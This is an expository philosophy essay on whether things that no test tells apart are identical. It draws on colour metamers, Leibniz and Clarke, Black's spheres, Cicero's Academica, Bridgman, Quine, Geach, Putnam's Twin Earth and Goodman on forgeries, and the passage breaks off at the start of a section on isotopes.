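# Whether Things That No Test Tells Apart Are the Same

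## What it means that no test tells two things apart

Two things are indistinguishable by a set of tests when every test in the set gives the same outcome for both. An old question in the theory of knowledge is what someone may conclude about two things when every test so far has given the same outcome for both. They might be one and the same thing, two things exactly alike, or two things that differ in some respect nobody has examined.

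Colour vision is a simple example. Gundlach, Frising and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing human color vision by breaking binocular redundancy*, displayed one patch of purple on a smartphone with a liquid crystal display and another on a cathode ray tube monitor. They used a beam splitter to see the patches side by side and adjusted the colours until they could see no difference. They then measured each patch with a spectrometer, which records how much light a source emits at each wavelength, and got two different curves. The screens produce light by different mechanisms, so they had made the same purple from different mixtures of wavelengths.

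The two purples match because daytime colour vision depends on three classes of light-sensitive cell, the cones, and each cone works as a photon counter. Brainard and Stockman explain in *Colorimetry* that a photon's wavelength affects the chance that a cone absorbs it, but makes no difference after that. The eye therefore reduces a whole spectrum to three numbers, and any two lights that yield the same three numbers match. Colour scientists call physically different lights that match "metamers". They write ~ for a match to the eye and = for a physical match. Lights that match physically must also match to the eye, but the two purples show that lights can match to the eye without matching physically.

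### Four claims

Someone who calls the two purples "the same" could be making any of four claims.

*Numerical identity* is being one and the same thing. The Evening Star and the Morning Star are numerically identical, because both are Venus. *Exact likeness* is sharing all qualitative properties, whether or not anyone can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* treats qualitative sameness as a matter of degree (two poodles are more alike than a poodle and a Great Dane), and exact likeness is the highest degree. Things are *indistinguishable by T* when they give the same outcome on every test in a stated set T. They are *not yet told apart* when the tests carried out so far have found no difference.

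The purples are indistinguishable by T if the only test in T is a normal human eye looking at the patches in that apparatus. They are not exactly alike, and they are not the same light. Before somebody measured them with a spectrometer, they were also not yet told apart.

The claims run from strong to weak. If two names pick out numerically the same thing, then what they name is exactly alike, since a thing cannot differ from itself. Things that are exactly alike have the same outcome on any test that responds only to qualitative properties. (If a test involves chance, "the same outcome" has to mean the same probability of each outcome, because one coin tossed twice can land two ways.) The weaker claims do not logically imply the stronger ones. "Not yet told apart" covers only the tests already run, which may amount to one glance at two screens in a dim room. "Indistinguishable by T" is stronger,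 since it also covers tests in T that nobody has run, but it leaves open every test outside T, including the one with the spectrometer.

### Leibniz's two principles

Two principles that link identity with likeness carry the name of the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. The first, Leibniz's Law or the indiscernibility of identicals, is that if x and y are one thing, then everything true of x is true of y:

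x = y → ∀F (Fx ↔ Fy)

Here F stands for any property, ∀F means "for every F", and ↔ means "if and only if". The identity of indiscernibles runs the other way. If everything true of x is true of y, then x and y are one thing:

∀F (Fx ↔ Fy) → x = y

According to Leibniz's Law, if something is true of a and, at the same moment, false of b, then a is not b. A few philosophers have questioned this inference in debates about vague identity, but the encyclopedia's entry on identity treats it as indispensable to having the concept of identity. One trustworthy difference is therefore enough to show that there are two things. Agreement in every respect shows that a and b are the same thing only if the identity of indiscernibles is true, and philosophers dispute that principle.

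In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*, part of his exchange with the English theologian Samuel Clarke, Leibniz argued that no two things are indiscernible, and that to suppose otherwise is to suppose "the same thing under two Names". He supported this with a story about a gentleman in the garden of Herrenhausen who thought he could find two leaves perfectly alike. Princess Sophia challenged him to do it, and he searched the garden for a long time without success. Leibniz added that two drops of water or milk will also look different under a microscope.

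Clarke's reply, which The Newton Project has transcribed, grants that no two leaves, and perhaps no two drops of water, are exactly alike, because such bodies are "very much compounded". But he argued that God could make two drops exactly alike, and that they would still be two drops: "Two things, by being exactly alike, do not cease to be Two."

The search in the garden cannot settle this, because it tests only whether leaves differ. Both men accepted that leaves do, but disagreed about what would follow if they did not. Clarke could not have won by producing two leaves that looked the same under every lens, since one might still have had an atom more than the other. Leibniz's real argument was theological. He held that God does nothing without a reason and could have no reason to arrange perfectly similar bodies in one order rather than another, so God would not have made such bodies.

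The principle also depends on what counts as a property. If "being identical with a" counts, the identity of indiscernibles is trivially true, because only a has that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* gives the usual remedy of admitting only "pure" properties, which involve no particular object, so being next to a tower counts but being next to the Eiffel Tower does not. A stronger version of the principle admits only pure properties that are also intrinsic, roughly those a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else. This version is easier to doubt because it rules out even two exactly similar cans in different surroundings.

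### Black's two spheres

The best-known objection applies to both versions. In Black's (1952) dialogue *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, one speaker asks the other to imagine a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature, colour and so on. Their relations do not distinguish them either, because each lies at the same distance from the centre of a sphere just like itself. If such a universe is possible, two different things can be exactly alike.

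A tries several ways of telling the spheres apart, such as having a traveller name one of them Castor or paint a red mark on it. B answers that the traveller's arrival would change the universe by adding a third thing to which the spheres could stand in different relations. A's more serious objection is that if it is logically impossible to tell the spheres apart, the claim that there are two cannot be verified and so has no meaning. If such a claim did have meaning, A adds, someone whose hands pass every conceivable test for being two might still have nine left hands, all indistinguishable from each other.

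B replies that one can count things without telling them apart. Two similar magnetic poles close together produce a characteristic field, which shows that there are two even if nobody can examine either pole separately. Two exactly similar distant stars might reveal their number through their combined gravitational effect. So measuring two things together can establish that there are two, even when measuring each separately would reveal no difference. If a joint measurement has already shown that there are two things, equal results from x and y are not evidence that x is y.

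Some philosophers resist the example by saying that the imagined scene could just as well contain one sphere at a distance from itself, or a single scattered object that fills two round regions. Others accept that there are two spheres but point out that each is some miles from the other and not from itself. The encyclopedia's entry on indiscernibles grants this last point but says it does not answer Black's objection, since both spheres have the pure property of being some miles from a sphere. The entry also notes that the "one sphere" reply may add nothing to a bare denial that indiscernible objects can exist.

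Black's case does not prove that two things can be exactly alike, because it assumes that whatever one can coherently imagine is possible. In the dialogue, A also objects that B put the number two into the description at the start. B replies that A should then find the hidden contradiction, which A does not do. The arguments on the other side also depend on strong premises, such as that God needs a reason for placing each thing where he does, that everything has an explanation, or that an object is a bundle of its properties. Inferring "one thing" from "exactly alike" requires a premise of that kind, which cannot be established by examining the objects.

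### How tests sort things

Practical comparisons rarely get as far as exact likeness. They concern a limited set of tests, and for those the logic is simple. Let each test t in a set T give each thing x an outcome, t(x). Then

x and y are indistinguishable by T if and only if t(x) = t(y) for every t in T.

Pawlak (1997) gives this definition for tables of data, with recorded attributes in place of tests. *Managing Uncertainty in Expert Systems* likewise calls two entities indiscernible by some columns of a table when their rows agree in all of those columns.

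Because the definition rests on equality of outcomes, it inherits the behaviour of equality. Everything matches itself. If x matches y, then y matches x, and if y also matches z, then x matches z. A relation with these features sorts things into classes that do not overlap, and that sorting is a *partition*. (Judgements of "no noticeable difference" are another matter, since such a match can fail to carry from pair to pair.)

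Adding a test u can split a class but never merge two, because x and y now stay together only if they were together before and u(x) = u(y). This splitting is called *refinement*. Removing a test can merge classes but never split one. For example, dichromats, who lack one of the three types of cone, accept every colour match that people with normal vision make, as Brainard and Stockman report, so their classes of matching lights are larger.

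Replacing one test with another can make things match that the old test told apart. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a coloured filter in front of both eyes can separate some metamers but can also make spectra match that used to look different, and it usually creates at least as many metamers as it destroys. They used a different filter for each eye and counted two spectra as matching only if they matched through both. Either filter alone separated the purples. In their simulation with random spectra, the pair of filters cut the number of metamers by a factor of up to about 15, though they had not yet tested how far the brain can use the extra information.

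A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take four samples and two tests, each with two possible outcomes.

| Sample | Colour | Density |
|---|---|---|
| a | red | high |
| b | red | high |
| c | red | low |
| d | blue | low |

The colour test gives the partition {a, b, c} {d}, and the density test gives {a, b} {c, d}. Together they give {a, b} {c} {d}, which singles out c, though neither test does so alone. Coarse tests can therefore make fine distinctions in combination. Two tests with two outcomes each can produce at most four classes, and twenty such tests can produce up to 2²⁰, a little over a million.

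The first two tests don't separate samples a and b, but a third might. A melting-point test could group a with c and b with d, which, combined with the earlier results, would separate all four samples. It could also leave a and b together. The only tests certain not to separate a and b are those whose outcomes the earlier results already determine. Weighing a litre of each sample would only repeat the density test.

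### Three questions, and what gives an examination its power

"May a and b be called the same?" combines three questions. The first is whether they are the same. This concerns the samples themselves, and anyone answering has to say whether "the same" means identical or alike. The second is whether the belief that they are the same is justified, which depends on the evidence, including which tests someone ran and what those tests could have found. The third is whether they may be treated alike for a given purpose, which depends on what the purpose requires and how serious a mistake would be.

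For the purples, the answer to each question is different. They are not the same, because their spectra differ. An observer who could only look at them would be justified in believing that other people with normal vision will see a match, but not that the spectra agree, since so many spectra produce the same colour. Two phones of the same model might well emit the same spectrum, but an observer who inferred this from the matching colours alone would be right by luck. As for treating the purples alike, Brainard and Stockman write that lights with equal values on the three numbers "may be substituted for one another". That is true for someone composing a picture on a screen, but not for someone lighting a dyed cloth, which reflects some wavelengths more than others and could look different under the two lights.

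For some purposes, people also need a particular object rather than one just like it. A museum might replace a stolen vase with an exact replica in its display, but an owner suing for the vase's return wants the original.

How strongly an equal result supports any of these answers depends on the examination's *power*, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when one exists. Power has five sources, which the two screens can illustrate. The first is what the examination can register. A spectrometer detects differences in light that the eye's three types of cone miss. The second is the number of observations, since averaging a thousand noisy readings can reveal a difference that one reading would miss. The third is what the examiner may do to the object. A magnet held against the cathode ray tube will distort its picture but hardly affect the liquid crystal display. The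 fourth is computation, because a flicker that follows a secret code may look random to anyone who cannot do the calculation that exposes the pattern. The fifth is whether the examiner may look inside. Opening the two cases would reveal a glass tube in one and a flat panel in the other, even if the light from both were equal at every wavelength.

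## Whether being the same depends on who examines

A spectrometer can distinguish two purples that look the same to the eye. Most people would say that the purples differed all along and that people couldn't see the difference. But someone could hold instead that the purples are the same for the eye and different for the spectrometer, and that there is no further fact about whether they are the same. If so, sameness depends on who is examining, and two things can stop being the same because someone built a better instrument.

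Hardly anyone denies that what people can find out depends on their senses, training and equipment. People disagree about whether sameness itself depends on these things too. The two claims are easy to confuse, and an ancient dispute about twins and eggs helps distinguish them.

### Twins, eggs and the poultry keepers of Delos

In one dialogue of Cicero's *Academica* (45 BCE), the Roman general Lucullus defends a Stoic theory of knowledge. Cicero replies for the Academics, the sceptics who ran Plato's school in the third and second centuries BCE.

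The Stoics based knowledge on impressions, the ways things appear to someone. As Cicero imagines the history, Zeno, the first Stoic, said that an impression gives knowledge if it comes from a real thing and has the form of that thing. Arcesilaus, who led the Academy, asked what would happen if a false impression could be just like a true one. Zeno saw that neither would then give knowledge, so he added that the impression must be of a kind that could not have come from anything else.

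The Academics argued that no impression meets this condition. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some impressions are false.
2. A false impression cannot give knowledge.
3. If two impressions do not differ, it cannot be that one gives knowledge and the other does not.
4. For every true impression from the senses, there could be a false one that does not differ from it.

It follows that the senses never give knowledge. According to Cicero, everybody accepts the second and third premises and only Epicurus and his followers reject the first, so the whole dispute is about the fourth.

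The Academics supported it with examples of lookalikes. Someone who sees Publius Servilius may take him for his twin Quintus. A single ring can leave a hundred impressions in the same wax. The sculptor Lysippus could have cast a hundred statues of Alexander from the same bronze in the same way, and Cicero asks how anyone would tell them apart.

Lucullus answers first that everything has some property of its own, so no two things are exactly alike, a doctrine the Stoics extended to hairs and grains. His second answer is that people can learn to see the differences. The Servilius twins' family could tell them apart when strangers could not, and a mother learns to distinguish her twins by constant practice. Although eggs were proverbially alike, people who kept hens for profit on Delos could look at an egg and say which hen had laid it. Painters see things in shadows that others miss, and a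 trained musician can name a piece from the flute player's first note.

Cicero thinks the experts help his side, because if seeing properly takes a skill that few people have, then most people's senses are not good enough. As for the wax, he asks whether Lucullus will now have to find a ring engraver as well as his Delian poultry keeper. He is also willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that no two things are exactly alike, because it is enough for him that two things can *seem* alike to the person looking at them.

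So the Stoics need the difference between the eggs to show up in the impression of the person who claims to know. A poultry keeper's skill at telling eggs apart doesn't help a customer who lacks it. Lucullus accepts this, and says that a wise person who meets similar things and has not noticed a distinguishing mark will withhold judgement until he has learned to see one through practice. This is consistent, but it means that people know less by looking than they suppose.

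The Academics assume little about Publius and Quintus themselves, only that they are indistinguishable by T, where T is a glance by this observer at this moment. They also make a much stronger assumption about knowledge, that even a correct identification is not knowledge if a lookalike is possible. Many philosophers now reject that assumption. In a well-known example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976, a driver sees a barn and knows that it is one. If the district were full of barn fronts made of painted board, he would not know it, even when looking at a real barn. On this view, knowledge depends on which lookalikes are actually around, so someone who meets Publius in a town that Quintus has never visited may know who he is.

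The dispute is also about when someone examines. Lucullus points out that people who wake from a dream can tell that it was a dream. The poet Ennius, who dreamed that he met Homer, wrote afterwards only that Homer had seemed to be there. Cicero replies that nobody doubts this, and that the question is how things appear to the dreamer during the dream, when the test that waking provides is not yet available.

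Lucullus also objects to an argument that proceeds by small steps. If a god can send someone a convincing false impression, the god can send one very like a true impression, then one that is hard to distinguish from it, then one that nobody can distinguish from it, and finally one that does not differ from it at all. Lucullus says that by this reasoning, wolves that resemble dogs will end up being dogs. He is right to resist the final step, since "nobody can distinguish them" does not imply "they do not differ". But Cicero does not need that step, because he is arguing about knowledge, which the next-to-last step is enough to undermine.

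Lucullus finally falls back on the practical argument that without some mark of truth there could be no memory, no crafts and no reason to act. The Academic Carneades had answered that people can act on a convincing impression that their other impressions do not contradict, without claiming to know that it is true. Lucullus thinks this is incoherent, because nobody can call an impression "like the truth" without a way of recognising the truth. But people can follow Carneades's advice without comparing their impressions with the truth. For example, a guest who is fairly sure that he is talking to Publius can call him Publius, and apologise if the man turns out to be Quintus.

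Both sides describe the stranger who takes the twins for one man as *mistaken*, which makes sense only if there are two men regardless of what the stranger can see. Neither side says that the twins are one man for strangers and two for their mother. The mother sorts the people she meets more finely than the stranger does, and she is right where the stranger is wrong.

### Sameness defined by tests

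In the twentieth century, some thinkers tied the meaning of sameness to methods of checking it. The best-known version appears in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) by the physicist Percy Bridgman, who was impressed by Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that whether two distant events happen at the same time does not depend on how anyone checks. Einstein asked what procedure would settle the matter, and found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman concluded that physicists should use only concepts they have procedures for applying, and he proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to apply it. People measure the length of a table by laying rods along it, but they calculate the distance to a star from the angles at which its light arrives. Bridgman held that these different operations define different concepts,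 which strictly speaking should have different names.

If this is right, two things are "the same length" only in the sense that they match by some stated procedure. By "indiscernible" Leibniz meant lacking any difference, whereas Bridgman's proposal concerns things that show no difference by a particular method. Leibniz's remark to Clarke about "the same thing under two Names" therefore does not endorse Bridgman's idea, though it can look as if it does. Leibniz's own example of two drops of water that can be told apart under a microscope counts against the view that failing to see a difference makes them one.

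The standard objection to Bridgman is that, on his view, someone who uses a new instrument measures a different quantity and learns nothing about the old one. Suppose a machinist lays two steel pins against a ruler marked in millimetres, and both come to 40. She then measures them with a micrometer and finds that one is 0.03 millimetres longer. She would naturally say that she had thought the pins were the same length and has found that they are not. A strict follower of Bridgman has to say that the pins are still the same in ruler-length and differ in micrometer-length, which is another quantity.

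The objection is only half right. Even on Bridgman's account, the machinist has discovered something, because nobody could have worked out from the ruler readings that pins that match by the ruler would fail to match by the micrometer. But the objection is right that she cannot say the micrometer *corrected* the ruler, since on his account each instrument correctly measures its own quantity. People routinely use one instrument to correct another. When a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer disagree, physicists look for a fault in one of them, or for a way in which the liquids expand unevenly, rather than concluding that there are two kinds of temperature.

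Bridgman's reply was that physicists may use one word for two procedures as long as the results agree, within experimental error, wherever both procedures apply. He added only that they have observed this agreement and that it might break down. This is sensible advice, and it fits the pins fairly well, because a ruler cannot be read to 0.03 millimetres. But it does not explain why anyone should expect the agreement. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that scientific concepts are useful because a few of them figure in many laws, and that a separate concept for every procedure would also destroy this usefulness. A law about how gas pressure varies with temperature would become a separate law for each kind of thermometer.

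A harder problem for Bridgman is that people can reasonably suspect a difference they cannot yet detect. Suppose a chemist has two white powders that give equal results on every test in her laboratory, and she suspects that they differ. If "the same" means "indistinguishable by the tests we have", her suspicion is false, and she has no reason to build a new instrument to check it. She could explain that she suspects some test nobody has invented yet would separate them. That is reasonable, but whether it is true does not depend on her, her laboratory or her century. Someone who defends the definition by counting every possible test therefore gives up the idea that sameness depends on who examines.

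### Quine's income groups and Geach's "same what?"

The American philosopher W. V. Quine discussed sameness relative to a vocabulary rather than to a set of instruments. In *Identity, Ostension, and Hypostasis* (1950), he recommended treating two objects as identical within a discourse if they are indistinguishable in its terms. His example was a discourse in which whatever applies to one person applies equally to everyone with the same income. The discourse becomes simpler if it is interpreted as being about income groups instead of people.

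Suppose a firm has four employees, two of whom earn 30,000 a year and two 40,000. To work out which tax band each salary falls in, we need to consider only two cases, 30,000 and 40,000. But the total wage bill is 140,000, and adding one salary for each group gives only 70,000. Employees on the same salary are therefore interchangeable only for questions that don't depend on how many of them there are.

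In later work Quine explained how to define a stand-in for identity in any language with a finite list of predicates. If the language has just one predicate F for single things and one predicate R for pairs, the definition is:

x = y if and only if (Fx ↔ Fy) ∧ ∀z(Rxz ↔ Ryz) ∧ ∀z(Rzx ↔ Rzy)

Under this definition, x and y are identical if F is true of both or of neither, they bear R to exactly the same things, and exactly the same things bear R to them. Whether Black's two iron spheres count as identical therefore depends on the choice of predicates. If the only predicate is "is made of iron", they do. If the language also has "is some miles from", they do not, because each sphere is some miles from the other but not from itself.

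Quine accepted that when a language's vocabulary is too poor, the definition falls short of real identity. He pointed out that no one can express the shortfall in that language, so for anyone who speaks only that language, the defined relation works as well as identity. He claimed that a theory unable to separate two people with equal salaries can do without them and refer to something coarser, such as income groups, but he never claimed that the two people are one. Adding the predicate "was born in" to the language about incomes changes the subject from income groups back to people, but the people existed all along, as Quine's own description of the example presupposes.

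The British philosopher Peter Geach drew a more radical conclusion from the same facts. He argued that if a predicate can function as identity in a small vocabulary but fail to do so once the vocabulary grows, then no predicate in any language can be shown to express identity without qualification. In his article *Identity* (1967), he maintained that "x is the same as y" is incomplete until we specify "the same what", and that x may be the same A as y without being the same B.

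Printed words are a convenient example. The phrase "no, no" contains one word twice. Call the first printed mark a and the second b. Then a is the same word as b, but a is not the same mark as b. The usual objection applies Leibniz's Law:

1. a is the same word as b.
2. a is the same mark as a.
3. If being the same word is a way of being identical, whatever is true of a is true of b.
4. So b is the same mark as a, which is false.

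Geach avoided the contradiction by rejecting the third step. He denied that being the same word, or the same anything, guarantees agreement in every respect that some language might express. Most philosophers instead say that the two marks are different things that are instances of one word, just as two copies of the *Academica* are instances of one book, so "same word" does not express identity between the marks. Geach's starting point also does not establish his conclusion. Even if no list of predicates guarantees that two things are identical, they may still be identical or not, just as a coin may be counterfeit or not even if no list of checks can rule out that it is.

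Geach's question is still worth asking because it removes one reason for thinking that sameness depends on the examiner. Two people who disagree about whether "no, no" contains the same thing twice may be counting different things. Once they agree to count words, or to count marks, the disagreement disappears. The answer is then the same for a printer as for someone who cannot read, although the latter will need help finding it.

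### Water and XYZ

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, gave the most influential argument that whether two things are the same can depend on facts that nobody's tests reveal. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) he asked readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like this one. The only relevant difference is that the liquid its English speakers call "water" is not H₂O but a compound with a long formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, fills the rivers and lakes, and falls as rain. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets, but after a chemical analysis they would report that the local "water" is XYZ.

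Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what their liquid was made of. He imagined an Earth speaker and a Twin Earth speaker who had the same beliefs about the stuff they called "water" and the same feelings when they drank it. No one in 1750 could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam nevertheless held that the Earth speaker's word applied to H₂O and the Twin Earth speaker's to XYZ, just as they would two centuries later.

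His explanation was that people use a word like "water" with the help of samples. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass and most of the other stuff that people around here call water. The speaker can be wrong about the glass, which might contain gin. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on the nature of the stuff, and finding out may take any amount of scientific work. Later work can overturn even an answer that had satisfied everyone.

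Putnam made the same point about gold and Archimedes. A piece of metal might have passed every test Archimedes could perform and still not have been gold. If he had said it was gold, he would have been wrong. Someone with modern equipment could have shown him that it behaved unlike gold in certain experiments, and he could have understood that this counted against his claim.

Someone who thinks that sameness is relative to tests might say that water and XYZ were the same liquid in 1750 and became different liquids when chemists learned to analyse them. But if a traveller had sealed a bottle of each in 1750 and chemists had analysed both a century later, they would have got different results, although nothing had happened to the contents. The obvious explanation is that the contents differed from the start. The relativist can instead say that the liquids were "the same for people in 1750",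 but this only means that nobody then could tell them apart, which Putnam also believed.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, doubted that the story makes sense. How a substance behaves depends on what it is made of, so a liquid with a very different and complicated formula could not evaporate, freeze and fall as rain exactly as water does. Kuhn thought visitors who found such a liquid ought to report that something was badly wrong with their chemistry. His criticism of the details is fair, but Putnam's argument needs only two substances that the tests available at some date could not tell apart and later tests could, such as gold and Archimedes's false gold.

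A deeper worry is that people decide which properties matter. Water from two taps differs in its dissolved minerals, but everyone calls it the same liquid. H₂O and XYZ differ in composition, and Putnam called them different liquids. He said two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, which for liquids are normally those of their inner structure. But he accepted that importance depends on interests, so it may seem that people determine what is the same as what after all.

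People's interests affect which question they ask about two things, but not the answer. A swimmer may care only whether a liquid will hold her up and not poison her, and by that standard XYZ and H₂O are alike. A chemist asks about composition, and by that standard they differ. The two liquids already differed in composition in 1750, when no one could investigate it, and wanting to float does not make a liquid able to support the swimmer. Similarly, a traveller can choose whether to ask how far a town is by road or in a straight line, but the choice does not affect either distance.

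This reply works better for "same in composition" than for the bare phrase "same liquid". Putnam mentioned jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look and feel similar but have quite different chemical structures. People kept calling both jade after chemists had distinguished them. Chemists who discovered isotopes similarly had to choose whether to call them one element. Joseph LaPorte argued in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that earlier usage often leaves such cases open, so scientists who settle them make a word more precise, whereas Putnam would say that they discover what it had applied to all along.

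If LaPorte is right, there may be no answer to whether the word "water", as an English speaker used it in 1750, applied to XYZ. There would still be an answer to whether the two liquids had the same composition. So whether two things are the same doesn't depend on who examines them, once we specify the respect in which they are supposed to be the same. When people leave the respect vague, what looks like a discovery may partly be a decision about how to use a word.

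### The forgery that nobody can see

Works of art are a harder case for this conclusion, because they are made to be looked at or listened to. If two paintings look exactly alike, any remaining difference may seem to matter only to historians and dealers. The critic Blake Gopnik takes this view, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *Art Placebo* (2013). He says that whenever a fake fools a connoisseur, the forger has taught everyone else not to trust connoisseurs. He also says that if a fake fools the expert eye, no one has reason to think it inferior to the original.

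Those two remarks are in tension, because the less one trusts the connoisseur's eye, the less it matters that the connoisseur saw no difference. Gopnik can avoid this problem by holding that a painting's value lies entirely in its effect on viewers. A fake that affects them in the same way would then be as good as the original, but the argument depends entirely on that assumption.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected that conclusion in *Languages of Art* (1968). He imagined a viewer looking at an original picture and a forgery of it. The viewer knows which is which, perhaps because a laboratory has tested them, but cannot tell them apart by merely looking. Goodman asked whether there could be an aesthetic difference between the pictures *for this viewer now*.

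Goodman began with the phrase "merely looking", which leaves out who is looking and when. Someone with a trained eye may see at once what a beginner misses, and the beginner may learn to see it later. Failing to see a difference today therefore does not show that one will never see it. Goodman then gave three reasons why the difference in origin matters even while the viewer sees no difference. Knowing about it is evidence that there may be a visible difference to learn to see. That knowledge also makes looking now a form of practice for seeing the difference. And it changes how the viewer ought to look now, including which details to examine and which other pictures to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) summarizes his conclusion that a picture's aesthetic properties include those that determine how one should look at it, as well as those one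 finds by looking.

Goodman took a real example of trained looking from the case of the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren. In the 1930s and 1940s van Meegeren painted pictures in the style of the seventeenth-century painter Johannes Vermeer and passed them off as lost Vermeers. Leading experts accepted them. In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling one of them to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it. People now find it hard to see how anyone could have taken these pictures for Vermeers.

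The philosopher Robert Hopkins explains in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* how this change could come about. While experts believed the fakes were genuine, they compared each newly found picture with a group of "Vermeers" that included van Meegeren's work. Each fake they accepted made the next one look more typical. After the confession, they could group the fakes separately and compare them with the real Vermeers, and features the fakes shared began to stand out.

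The confession mattered because it sorted the pictures correctly before anyone could do so by eye. But the case only partly supports what Goodman said about the two pictures. Van Meegeren made new paintings, which differed visibly from every Vermeer, rather than copying existing ones, and people learned to recognise a style. This does not show that anyone could learn to tell an original from a really good copy.

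### Hopkins on perfect doubles

Hopkins thinks that the debate about Goodman has suffered because few people have stated the opposing view clearly. He calls it Manifestationism and reduces it to two principles:

- **P1.** A feature of an object is aesthetically significant only if it figures in people's experience of the object.
- **P2.** A feature figures in a person's experience only if that person can discriminate cases where it is present from cases where it is absent.

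A person can discriminate a feature, in the sense used here, if they can sort presentations of objects by whether the objects have it, with few mistakes. Most people can do this for colours, but no one can do it for ground-breaking originality just by looking, since originality depends on what other artists had done before. So if both principles are true, originality is not an aesthetic feature, and two pictures do not differ aesthetically for a person who cannot tell them apart. It also follows that if nobody could ever tell them apart, they do not differ aesthetically at all.

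Goodman replies by disputing P2. To explain his reply, Hopkins borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* moulded in relief like a map of hilly country. To people in that society, Picasso's canvas would be a perfectly flat guernica. It looks violent and dynamic to us, but Walton thought it would look cold or lifeless to them. The same object can therefore look different depending on what a viewer compares it with. If so, two objects that a viewer cannot tell apart can also look different to that viewer, provided that the viewer thinks of them differently.

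A comedian can persuade an audience to hear absurd English sentences in an Italian aria. The aria will then sound different to them, but they will have learned nothing about it. Goodman therefore has to explain why the change in how the forgery looks is different from the change in how the aria sounds. He answers that the first slight shift in how the pictures look is right because it is a step towards being able to tell them apart.

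Hopkins objects that if the two pictures are perfect doubles, nobody will ever be able to tell them apart, so there is no later discrimination to justify the present difference in how they look. Goodman answered that looking could never prove that two pictures are perfect doubles, since there might always be a difference that no one has noticed yet. Anyone who denies that they differ aesthetically would therefore be relying on some proof other than looking, which fits badly with the claim that looking is all that counts.

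According to Hopkins, this answer works only against someone who holds P2 in its original form. An opponent could revise P2 to require that the person can discriminate the feature now *or could come to do so*. Pictures that a viewer could learn to tell apart may then differ aesthetically today, but perfect doubles cannot. Goodman says nothing that refutes this position, and his own reasoning seems to lead to it. Hopkins calls his refusal to accept it stubborn resistance to the logic of his own view.

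Hopkins keeps P1 and drops the link with discrimination altogether. In his account, perfect doubles differ aesthetically if they meet two conditions:

- **(A)** It is possible to experience the two differently, even though nobody could ever tell them apart.
- **(B)** Those are the right ways to experience them, because they reflect how the two objects actually are.

Two canvases can match in every visible detail even though one broke new ground and the other is a later copy. By comparing either canvas with what came before, a viewer can see it as original, and can also see either as derivative. But only the first is original, so a viewer who sees the copy that way is mistaken. However, perfect doubles always share any aesthetic feature that consists only in being able to look a certain way to people, because each can look any way the other can.

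Condition (B), like Putnam's argument, relies on facts that hold whether or not anyone can detect them. Who painted a canvas, and when, does not depend on whether anyone can tell from its surface, just as the composition of a liquid in 1750 did not depend on whether chemists could determine it. A defender of P2 may reply that a viewer who sees the first canvas as original is right only by luck, since the copy would have produced the same experience. Hopkins agrees that a viewer surrounded by perfect doubles would not know by looking which one was original. But the viewer might know it in another way, and in a world without such doubles might know it by looking, just as people know barns by sight where there are no fake barns. Hopkins also sees no reason to think that a difference cannot be aesthetic just because nobody can perceive it.

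Hopkins finds it harder to settle the objection that each double can give a viewer every experience the other can, so there seems to be no reason to go and look at the original. He answers that there may be a reason, because in front of the original the experience is true. Robert Nozick raised the question of whether people have reason to care about this, when it makes no difference to how anything seems to them, with his imaginary "experience machine", which gives its users the experience of any life they like while they float in a tank. Hopkins leaves that question open. He also admits that he has not shown that people can literally see a painting *as* original, as condition (A) requires, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who say they cannot. His argument therefore allows for an aesthetic difference between perfect doubles but does not establish that there is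 one.

### The same work

Even if a perfect copy were as good as the original, it might not be the same *work*. Goodman thought that whether it is depends on the art. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, only the canvas that Raphael painted in 1505 is the *Madonna del Granduca*, and even the most exact duplicate is a copy. An etching can exist in many prints, but they must all come from the artist's plate. In these arts, a work's identity depends on its history, so comparing surfaces cannot establish that two objects are the same work, however good the examiner's eyes are, though surface differences may still reveal a copy.

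Music is different, because an orchestra can play Beethoven's Fifth from a newly printed score and it is still Beethoven's Fifth. The notes only have to comply with the score. Goodman applied this rule so strictly that a brilliant performance with one wrong note is not, technically, a performance of the work, while a miserable one with no mistakes is. He knew that people don't ordinarily talk this way, and he didn't want to change how they talk. Oddly, his rule means that two performances can sound almost exactly alike without being performances of the same work. Performances of the same work can also sound very different, because a score leaves matters such as tempo partly to the players.

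Goodman held that a novel is its text. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a twentieth-century Frenchman called Pierre Menard sets out to write a book that coincides word for word with *Don Quixote*. Goodman said that Menard had merely produced another copy of Cervantes's text, though perhaps he had also suggested a new way of reading it. On this view, someone who knows no Spanish can tell whether two texts are the same novel by comparing their spelling and punctuation.

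## New instruments, and experiments that respond to sameness itself

Putnam imagined a liquid that passes for water. Chemists found a real case of this kind shortly before the First World War, when substances that no chemical test could separate turned out to have atoms of different weights.

### Isotopes

John Dalton, who founded modern atomic theory early in the nineteenth century, held that all atoms of an element are alike, including in weight. Later chemists arranged the elements in the periodic table. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for the British chemist Frederick Soddy, they assumed that each square held one element with one atomic weight.

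Research on radioactivity cast doubt on this assumption. A radioactive atom changes into an atom of another kind when it gives off a particle. By 1910 researchers had listed dozens of the resulting substances, identifying each by how fast it decayed and what it emitted. Chemists could not separate some of these substances from known elements, or from each other.

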